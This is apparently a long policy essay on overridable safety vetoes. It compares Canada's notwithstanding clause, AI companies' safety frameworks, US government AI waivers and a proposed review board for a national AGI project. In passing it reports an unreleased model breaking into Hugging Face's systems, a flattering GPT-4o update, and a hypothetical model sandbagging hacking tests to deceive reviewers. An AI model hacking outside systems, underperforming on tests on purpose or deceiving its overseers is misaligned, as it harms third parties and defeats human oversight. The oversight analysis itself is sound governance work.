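Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality. The clause does not apply to democratic rights such as voting and standing for election. A legislature needs only an ordinary majority and does not have to give reasons. The declaration lapses after five years, but the legislature can renew it as often as it likes.

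Canada's notwithstanding clause was part of the bargain that produced the Charter in 1982, because several provincial premiers did not want judges to have the last word. It is the clearest example of a constraint that politicians accepted because they could override it. *The Charter's Missing Safeguard* (Rovinsky 2026) explains that these politicians expected voters to discourage the clause's use.

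In 2022, public resistance led Ontario to abandon a use of Canada's notwithstanding clause, which lets legislatures override certain Charter rights. The province had invoked it in a law that imposed a contract on about 55,000 school support workers and banned them from striking. The workers walked out anyway, and other unions prepared for a general strike. Four days after the law passed, Premier Doug Ford promised to repeal it, and the legislature did so the following week.

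Other governments have suffered much less political damage for using the notwithstanding clause. Quebec used it in 2019 for Bill 21, which bans some public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols such as headscarves at work. The governing party won a larger majority at the next election. In 2023 Saskatchewan used the clause for a law requiring parental consent before schools use a new name or pronoun for a pupil under 16. In October 2025 Alberta used it to end a strike by about 51,000 teachers, and by the end of the year the province had also applied it to three laws affecting transgender people.

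Part of the difference is who bears the burden. Ontario's law affected a large, organised workforce that could close schools within a day. The people most affected by Quebec's law belong to religious minorities, and most Quebecers support the ban. Rovinsky argues that elections may then help keep an override in place, because politicians gain votes by defending it. But Alberta's teachers were organised too, and they went back to work. Being able to resist was evidently not enough without being willing to break the law, and perhaps the Alberta government had learned from Ontario to expect a fight.

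A president who overrides a safety board might also meet little resistance, because the people with most to lose from an accident might be unorganised or live abroad.

Quebec also used the clause before any court had ruled on Bill 21. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, considers this an implicit admission that the law violated Charter rights. Using the clause was equivalent to waiving a safety veto. The governments of Saskatchewan and Alberta also did not wait for a final court ruling. A legislature that acts first avoids contradicting a judgment that voters can read.

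### What the Supreme Court decided about Bill 21

The Supreme Court of Canada largely upheld Quebec's Bill 21 on 27 November 2026. Six of the seven judges agreed that the province had validly used its override power, according to the court's summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). All seven found that part of the law violated democratic rights where it applied to members of the provincial legislature, and that the override power does not cover those rights. Three judges would also have struck down central parts of the law under the Charter's guarantee of sex equality.

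The judges also considered whether a court can declare that a law violates rights even though the clause keeps it in force. Such a declaration would not stop the government, but voters would know what the judges thought. The Court's summary lists four judges in favour of this power.

Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that this settles the matter. Three judges said that courts cannot make such declarations. Four disagreed, but only Justice Nicholas Kasirer had to decide the question, because the other three would have struck down parts of the law on other grounds. The Court will return to the question in March 2027, when nine judges are due to hear an appeal about Saskatchewan's law. Mach (2026), in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, reports that lawyers expect the ruling to encourage more challenges to laws that use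 the clause. *Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec’s Bill 21* (Calgary Dispatch, 2026) says the ruling also has important implications for Alberta's recent laws.

If courts have this power, Canada's arrangement will be closer to a safety veto with a published refusal. The power would also partly remedy the problem of waivers granted in advance, because reviewers could still give their opinion afterwards. For Bill 21, however, the Supreme Court's opinion came more than seven years after the law passed. A safety board that assessed a training run only after a waiver had let it start would need to work much faster to be useful.

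### When an override expires

Under the five-year limit, a government that wants to keep an override has to defend it again. Canadian legislatures also last no more than five years, so an election always comes before a renewal.

Quebec has let one prominent override lapse. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down the province's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French, and the government used the notwithstanding clause to keep the ban for outdoor signs. When that declaration was about to expire in 1993, a new law allowed other languages as long as French was more prominent. By then the issue had become less heated, and the United Nations Human Rights Committee had criticised the ban. The government could have renewed the override, but the deadline required it to make a decision.

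The legislature renewed the declaration protecting Bill 21, which was due to expire in 2024. Public support had held up, so the deadline gave opponents another debate but little chance of winning it. Expiry helps most when opinion has shifted or new evidence has appeared, and when politicians would otherwise leave an old decision alone.

NASA's 1983 waiver had no expiry date, even though evidence against the seals accumulated. If it had lapsed after a year, someone would have had to renew it in March 1984, weeks after a flight returned with two eroded rings, and again in March 1985, after the worst damage up to then. But Mulloy's waivers lasted for only one flight each, and he renewed them every time. An expiry date does little if the same person can renew the waiver without new evidence and without telling anyone else.

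An expiry date is also of little use for a single irreversible decision. A president's permission for one training run might still have years left when the run finished. An expiry date is more useful for a standing exemption, which engineers could go on using long after the tests that justified it were out of date. AI is developing so quickly that five years would be far too long for such an exemption, and even one year might cover several generations of models.

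## Overridable safety reviews in AI companies and US government AI policy

The leading AI companies already review their models for catastrophic risks, but their executives can usually proceed even if the reviewers object. A national AGI project would face the same risks, and the president would be in roughly the same position as a company's chief executive.

### Who can say no inside a company

The table compares the procedures in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026). Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its web page about the policy on 2 December 2026.

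| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees | Internal experts, whose draft report other employees criticise |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy |
| Who above them can step in? | The board can reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve some decisions in advance |
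| Who else learns of it? | A board committee, employees who ask for a summary, and the public for major releases | The board, the trust and employees, and the public in a redacted version |

OpenAI's group can only advise. Leaders may decide without its participation, and under the framework it has no ability to "filibuster", so a release doesn't have to wait for its opinion. Leaders also appoint its members for one-year terms, so they can remove a troublesome one by not renewing the appointment. The framework does not name the members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out in April 2025, so outsiders may not notice if one leaves.

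The board's power to reverse a decision is stronger on paper. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, welcomed this power because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive. But it also questioned whether directors would hear of a decision in time and feel able to reverse it, and raised the concern that the structure had no veto points. A president who overrode a safety board would have no such board above them, only Congress and the courts.

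Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. It requires a written justification of why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. British ministers don't have to state in advance what would change their minds. But OpenAI's leaders write the same justification whether or not the Safety Advisory Group agreed with them, and neither document commits OpenAI to publishing the group's recommendation. Readers of a new model's safety documents therefore can't necessarily tell whether the reviewers favoured releasing it.

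At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive, but the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. If both must agree, the company's procedure gives the officer a veto that the chief executive cannot override. If the chief executive prevails, the officer is only an adviser. The officer also interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches, although employees can complain to someone else. Complaints about the officer go to at least one board member.

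Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that appoints some of the directors, normally hear of a decision afterwards. Both have to approve it in advance if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway. This rule applies however dangerous the model is. Anthropic's executives therefore need extra approval each time they rely heavily on a rival's progress as a reason, whereas a president could keep reusing it without any. They could avoid the rule by playing down how much the comparison mattered, but at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and might object.

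The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these reports let Anthropic signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. This is close to the open admission that Gross wanted from officials who break the law in an emergency, except that the public doesn't get to vote on it. Outside experts must sometimes review a report. They can publish their disagreement but can't stop the company, and they may finish their review after the model is in use.

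Under Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The wording lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or". The power to approve plans gives these bodies more authority than OpenAI's advisory group has. But if approval from any one council is enough, developers can take their plan to the council most likely to approve it.

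### Rewriting the standard

A company that expects to fall short of its own standard can change the standard instead of overriding it. Anthropic's policy used to commit the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The third version, in February 2026, replaced this commitment with plans that the company expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

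Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match those measures. Neither condition holds in a race where some competitors are careless, though the company says it might pause anyway.

Anthropic made an earlier, narrower change on 14 May 2025, when it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its next tier of models. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic said it made the change because the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and because few employees could steal a model. This may well have been right, but if Anthropic would otherwise have missed the standard, the change also spared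 it from needing a waiver.

Anthropic makes such changes more openly than most organisations make exceptions. Its board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes each new version with a record of what changed. However, a count of overrides would not include these changes.

OpenAI's framework contains something closer to a waiver. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

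### Reviews that companies skipped, shortened or overruled

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most advanced models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without that approval. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nobody told OpenAI's own board. The independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

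In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The Indian test was only one of several episodes that had damaged their trust. Altman returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The test became widely known in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described it to the New York Times. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

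The directors had the formal power to overrule the chief executive, but they learned of the skipped review by chance, and most of them lost their positions for using their greatest power over him. Congress might have the same difficulty with a president who bypassed a safety board in a secret project.

In May 2024 OpenAI's safety team had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A review that must finish by a fixed date can't delay a release, even if it has the formal power to do so.

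OpenAI has also admitted to overruling its testers. In April 2025, some of them felt that an update to GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly but, like the Thiokol engineers who opposed Challenger's launch, they had no numbers to support their concern. The company released the update because automated tests and user trials had gone well. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later publicly called the release the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when testers could not quantify them.

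### Pauses in 2026

During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Without monitoring, there was no warning that an executive would have had to override.

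OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by suspending reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and extended its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

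That last rule is close to an automatic pause. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas on the eve of the Challenger launch the burden fell on those who wanted to delay. But the rule depends on staff following it, and a company under pressure could become quick to dismiss warnings as false alarms.

At about the same time, OpenAI found signs that Astra, a model in development, might reach the framework's Critical level of hacking ability. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's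 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, at the end of September the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it thought developers should have to write before continuing such training.

Accounts also differ on who was left to do the assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July, but OpenAI insists the team still exists. An advisory group that depends on other employees for test results would have less information if those employees moved elsewhere, much as the nuclear safety board could not finish reviews without the Energy Department's documents.

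Like OpenAI, Anthropic has slowed down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped general releases of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. These pauses are evidence that executives will sometimes give up speed for safety. They are much weaker evidence about reviewers' power, because OpenAI's account of its pause does not mention a refusal by the Safety Advisory Group. A chief executive's decision to pause does not show what would happen if an adviser called for a pause and the chief executive disagreed.

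### Waivers for autonomous weapons and civilian AI

Since 2012, the Pentagon has required senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Approval is required before development and again before the weapons enter service, when one of the three officials is different. The directive exempts several categories, including some defensive systems that a human operator supervises.

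The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review, so part of the check remains and an identifiable official is responsible for each waiver. But urgent need is easy to claim in wartime, as the record of emergency arms sales suggests, and the deputy secretary works for the same department that wants the weapon. A law passed in December 2024 requires yearly reports to Congress that list the weapons approved and any waivers. These reports would show how often the deputy secretary waived the review, but not how many weapons the reviewers would have rejected.

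Civilian agencies follow a different rule, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 from April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such a system before use, assess its impact and monitor it, among other things. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system after determining in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency has to track its waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary.

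This waiver is better designed than the one for weapons in three ways. It covers one system at a time, requires a reason tied to that system, and gives the public something to read. But the officer who grants it belongs to the agency that wants to use the system, and may also be responsible for increasing the agency's use of AI.

Agencies can also avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a system is not high-impact, since the minimum practices then don't apply. A summary that lists no waivers might mean that an agency followed every practice, or that it classified too few systems as high-impact. A reviewer would have to check the classifications as well as the waivers to find out which.

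The memorandum does not apply to national security systems. A national AGI project would probably count as one, so the stricter procedure would cover software that helps decide benefit claims but not the project itself.

### A standing body for removing barriers

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that treats many internal requirements as obstacles. It tells officials to remove these obstacles in areas including testing and certification, permission to operate software on military networks, contracting and data sharing. It also tells them to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The strategy creates a standing body that can waive requirements not set by statute.

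Under an ordinary waiver rule, the person who wants an exception has to explain why the rule should not apply. A standing waiver body could reverse this. Its members' job is to remove barriers, so they are likely to ask the office that imposed a test why it is still necessary. If nobody answers in time, or the answer is unconvincing, they waive the test. The strategy makes this reversal explicit for data by requiring an official who denies a request from the Pentagon's chief AI office to justify the denial to a more senior official within days.

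There is a reasonable case for the reversal. Large organisations accumulate requirements that nobody would adopt today, and an official who has to defend an old form may find that it serves no purpose. Failing to field a useful system can also lead to deaths. But in such a dispute, a safety test would have the same disadvantage as the Philadelphia drug alert, because the delays it causes are easier to document than the accidents it prevents.

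How much the burden shifts depends on what the body records. If each waiver included the objecting office's reasons and a reply, it would resemble a British ministerial direction. If the body recorded only how many barriers it had removed, its members would have a reason to treat every refusal as a failure, and offices that expected to lose would probably stop objecting.

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute. Read literally, the strategy could therefore let the body waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, although the directive reserves that decision for the deputy secretary. The body could likewise waive review by a safety board if the Pentagon set up the board by directive, but not if Congress created it by law.

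### A review with no power to refuse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

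Agencies must also design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts of the order allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers can decline to take part, so neither period is an automatic pause.

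The order creates no power to refuse a release. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Even if the tests alarmed the officials, the order would not require the company to wait, change the model or explain why it was going ahead. It also does not require the officials to recommend anything. This arrangement is weaker than a comply-or-explain rule, and in some respects weaker than the formal advice OpenAI's own reviewers give.

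The assessment also covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify just because it was likely to deceive its developers, however dangerous it might be.

A voluntary review can still put pressure on a company. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), emphasises that the order sets up substantial procedures, including classified tests by the NSA, even though it is voluntary. A developer that skipped the review and then had an accident would face awkward questions from customers and Congress. But if a developer ignored a private warning from officials and the warning stayed secret, the public would not know.

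The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to participate, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also describes a memorandum the president issued three days after the order, directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The memorandum requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable, so officials have to pursue speed and caution at once.

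The administration has nevertheless required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, which contrasts this with the order's approach. The suspension was probably connected with the 18 days in June when two leading American models were unavailable. An administration can evidently stop a model from being used when it wants to, but the order does not give a safety body the right to object when the administration would rather go ahead.

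### Why so few overrides are public

Companies and agencies make many decisions about AI models, but only a few overrides have become public, perhaps because executives listen to their reviewers. The pauses of 2026 make this explanation more plausible than it would have been two years earlier, because they were costly and OpenAI's began during a race to build more capable systems.

Weak safety reviews would also make a count of zero overrides almost certain. Nobody needs to override OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to release a model, because its disagreement does not stop the release. Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to issue a refusal that someone could override.

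The way the known cases came out also suggests that such cases are not normally disclosed. An employee in a hallway told OpenAI's directors about the Indian test, and a former employee told the public more than a year later. Journalists learned of the rushed testing of GPT-4o from people inside the company. OpenAI itself disclosed that it had overruled testers, but only after users noticed the model behaving strangely. The formal review procedures made none of these three cases public, so there are probably others.

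Weak reviews and nondisclosure therefore seem to explain more of the low count of overrides than executives' restraint does, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Anthropic's reports could eventually provide better evidence. The company has to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in its previous report and explain decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports. But its own executives decide which departures are noteworthy, and the yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

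## Designing an overridable veto for a national AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts that Congress would empower to allow or forbid an AGI project's most dangerous steps. Engineers would stop before a new model's main training, after it, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint they would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe enough. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A simple majority would be enough for minor decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new test.

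Between checkpoints, anyone on the technical teams who suspected an imminent danger could also halt a training run through a duty officer. The officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring staff within about an hour, and a credible concern would reach the board and a senior executive-branch official a few hours later. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would decide whether to resume if nobody had settled the matter at a lower level. An employee who wanted to sabotage the project could therefore stop it only briefly without senior support.

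Hastings-Woodhouse proposes choosing members much as presidents choose the nuclear safety board's, but giving them binding rather than advisory power. One reason is that advisers can end up with only a token role. In 1945 a government committee on atomic energy consulted four physicists who were not full members and whose recommendations were not binding. Another is that a project racing a rival will tend to favour people with less alarming assessments, and may accept some risk of catastrophe when tests are inconclusive. Binding power is also more practical here than in most industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000 employees to oversee 54 power plants, whereas the members of one board could themselves rule on a single project's largest models.

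The proposal lets the president order an immediate halt but does not cover what happens if the president wants to proceed after the board has refused. If Congress made the board's refusal binding, the president's main lawful way around it would be to replace the board's members. That has become easier since 2020 because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal.

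The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, although Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the two overlap. An override rule could use the same division. The president could decide that the race with a rival justifies a risk, but could not declare the risk smaller than the board had found. British ministers already override officials in this way when they accept that a plan is poor value but go ahead with it anyway.

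Nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that long pauses are likely. The president would receive many refusals made only because nobody could show that a model was safe, and might dismiss a later one made because the board had found something dangerous. The board should therefore state the reason for each refusal. Engineers might also learn to write persuasive safety cases for unsafe models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a limit on a measured quantity.

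### One refusal from start to finish

Suppose Congress created a five-member board like this one but let the president override most of its refusals. A technician then notices that a model in training does worse on hacking tests whenever it detects that it is being tested, so it may be hiding what it can do.

| When | What happens | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The technician halts the run through the duty officer | Hastings-Woodhouse, drawing on stop-work rules in factories and construction |
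| Hour 1 | A written justification reaches the compliance and risk-monitoring staff | Hastings-Woodhouse, including the deadline |
| Hour 6 | The board and a senior White House official receive the report | Hastings-Woodhouse; the exact hour is illustrative |
| Day 3 | Two of the five members vote to resume, when four votes are necessary. The board files a written refusal and asks for 14 days of tests | Supermajority from Hastings-Woodhouse; written objections from British departments; numbers illustrative |
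| Day 10 | The president signs an override that answers each finding, on the first day the rules allow | Written reasons from the nuclear safety board's statute; the wait is illustrative |
| Day 11 | Eight congressional leaders receive the refusal and the president's reasons | Covert-action law lets presidents notify the same eight; the deadline is illustrative |
| Day 17 | The test results arrive | Illustrative |
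| Day 18 | The run resumes, unless the tests found a new danger | Notice before action from arms-sales law; the length is illustrative |
| Day 78 | The override lapses unless the president renews it with new evidence | Expiry from Canada's notwithstanding clause; the 60 days are illustrative |
| One year | Officials review whether to publish the file | US law already requires such reviews for important surveillance-court rulings; the date is illustrative |

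The early steps have to be fast, and the government has shown that they can be. After American agencies set up a system for urgent intelligence warnings in 1959, the average time for a warning to reach the White House fell within a year from nine and a half hours to less than one. The later steps are deliberately slow, and the two waits, before the signature and after the notice to Congress, last just long enough for the tests to finish before the run resumes.

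If the tests find something that the president's order did not address, the order should no longer cover the run. The president could sign a new one, but only after reading the new result. Without this rule, a president could sign the order on day 10 and never learn what the tests found.

The board files its refusal before the president's staff may speak to board members, to guard against the kind of pressure that Thiokol gave in to. The president must sign any override in person.

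Requiring approval also changes the effect of vacancies. When the nuclear safety board's seats are empty, the plants keep operating, but an empty board for the AGI project could not approve anything, so the president would have to appoint members or sign an override for each step. To prevent evasion, the rules would have to count a missing approval as a refusal.

A disadvantage of the supermajority requirement is that it makes narrow refusals politically easy to override. If three of the five members had voted to resume, the board would still have refused, but the president could truthfully have told Congress that most of the safety experts were in favour. Perhaps such refusals should be easy to override, since the board was nearly persuaded.

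### Reasons that the public cannot read

In this example, only a few people outside the executive branch read the president's reasons. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* that giving reasons in secret can still discipline officials. Officials who have to justify a decision must gather evidence and show their argument to colleagues in other agencies, who are often better informed than the public and less worried about pleasing it. These colleagues also remember earlier reasons, and one who is unhappy with an inconsistent decision might leak it.

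This works less well when the president makes the decision, as with an override. Deeks acknowledges that officials can do little about a president's poor reasons unless the decision leaks. George W. Bush once told the journalist Bob Woodward, "I do not need to explain why I say things." Even when the decision is made below the president, the people who read the reasons in secret can fail as a check. Government lawyers wrote secret memos approving harsh interrogation techniques, and other officials relied on them for several years. Officials can also give formulaic reasons, such as citing a subsection of the rules to justify classifying a document.

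People who do not work for the president should therefore read the president's reasons. Congress changed the covert-action law in 2010 to require written reasons, after serious disputes about how presidents were notifying it. The veto statute should also name who receives the reasons, since Deeks warns that an administration may arrange its activities so that it reports to the least demanding committee. Members of Congress also need to ask questions, and in a separate Lawfare article Deeks urges administrations to welcome in-person classified briefings.

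But if the eight leaders cannot discuss an override in public, they have no way to turn voters against it. They could hold up the project's funding, though they would have trouble explaining why to their colleagues. A short public summary would help. The rules on nuclear secrets are a precedent, since they require officials who classify or declassify information to be able to produce a publishable version of their justification, even if the full one is secret.

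At a minimum, the government could publish the number of overrides every quarter, though British governments refuse to reveal even the number of confidential directions. A rival that learned of an override could infer that a large training run was under way, but might already know that from the data centre's power consumption.

### Making repeated overrides harder

By 2020 the United States had been under one state of emergency or another for forty years, according to *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020). In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless the legislature renews them, and that each renewal should need a larger majority than the last to stop renewal from becoming routine.

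A training run may finish before its first renewal, so a designer would do better to tie the approval requirements to the number of overrides than to the number of months. For example, the president could make the first override in any 12-month period without Congress. The second would lapse after 60 days unless both houses approved it by a simple majority, the third would need 60%, and the fourth 70%. In the simple cost model, the political cost would then rise with each override instead of falling.

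The illustrative rule would also reverse the burden of winning votes. Opponents of the 2019 emergency arms sales needed two-thirds of each house to defeat President Trump's vetoes, or 67 votes in a full Senate. Under the rule, 41 senators could end the third override and 31 could end the fourth.

A small minority could abuse that power by demanding unrelated favours. The president might present a third override as an extension of the second. A requirement for rising majorities also restrains a government least at the start, when people are most frightened. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Senate authorised military force by 98 votes to none. A rival's sudden breakthrough in AI might produce a similar vote. Ackerman's rule would then begin to restrain the president only months later. That would help against gradual erosion, but it would be too late to stop a single disastrous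 run.

### How many gates to build

More gates give the board more chances to catch a dangerous model, but also more chances to refuse a harmless one. Suppose that at each gate the board has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous model and a 10% chance of refusing a harmless one. With one gate, it catches half the dangerous models. With four independent gates, it catches 94% of them but refuses 34% of the harmless ones at least once.

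These figures are too generous because they assume that each gate is an independent test. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and a model that deceives reviewers at one gate will probably deceive them at the next if the tests are similar. An additional gate is most useful if reviewers check something different there. For example, they can check the building's security and the plan for halting the run before training, then examine what the finished model does before internal use.

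The president's attention is the other limit. If the project trained three large models a year and each had to pass four gates, the board would receive 12 requests a year. If it refused a quarter of them, the president would face three refusals a year. On the earlier assumptions about erosion, the third override would come after about 16 months, and the veto would by then have lost most of its political force.

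The president should therefore see only some of the board's refusals. Staff can settle disputes about small experiments, and the board can approve a model for some purposes and withhold approval for others until it has better evidence. Only a refusal that stops the project's largest model needs to go to the president. The hospital experiments also support this, since warnings worked best when they were rare and usually right. Staff might settle a serious dispute too leniently, so the board should be able to review any case it wants.

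### What a wait can buy

A waiting period can apply to a training run or to what the project does with the finished model, and the effects differ greatly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also announced that the company would try a 14-day version. Separately, Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) from November until at least January.

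In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
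| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research: 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: 4 weeks. Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence: 126 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |

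The 2-to-3-day figure is a median, and it assumes that research continues during the six weeks. Engineers can keep improving their methods and existing models, so pretraining starts with a better recipe. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The waiting periods achieve more because they apply to every new model and slow the research itself. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly worse. The estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

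*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks can be a lot for a company to give up against its competitors and still be very little for a world that wants more time before dangerous AI arrives.

A short delay can still make a project safer by changing the order of events. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its model's alignment and the security of its weights. If better security takes five weeks to install, a six-week delay means the new model is never exposed to thieves under the old protection, even if powerful AI arrives only three days later. In the worked example, the 18-day pause is useful because the tests take 14 days. A four-day pause would have delayed the project without giving the president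 any new information.

The benefit of a pause disappears if nobody uses the time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. There is no evidence of this, but outsiders could not easily tell. A safety board could, if the rules required the project to list the work it would do during a pause and report the results.

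The estimates also suggest that an automatic pause should cover more than the disputed run. If engineers halt a run but use the unfinished model to speed up their research, the project loses little time and much of the danger remains. None of these waits would satisfy the AI Futures Project, which thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

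### Steps the president should not be able to authorise alone

A president's mistake matters most when nobody can undo it. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of being disastrous, and more tests would reveal the danger half the time but cause a delay that does 10 units of harm. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, the tests prevent 50 on average and are well worth the delay. If operators could shut the model down quickly and limit the harm to 100, the tests prevent only 5, which is less than the harm from the delay. This is the argument for a mixed design, with a hard stop for irreversible steps and an overridable veto for the rest.

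The hard-stop list might include publishing a model's weights, connecting the model to weapons, letting it run on computers outside the project, and letting it build its successors without human approval. Hastings-Woodhouse wants firm limits on how much authority people give AI systems that do research. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its successors with no human involvement or understanding.

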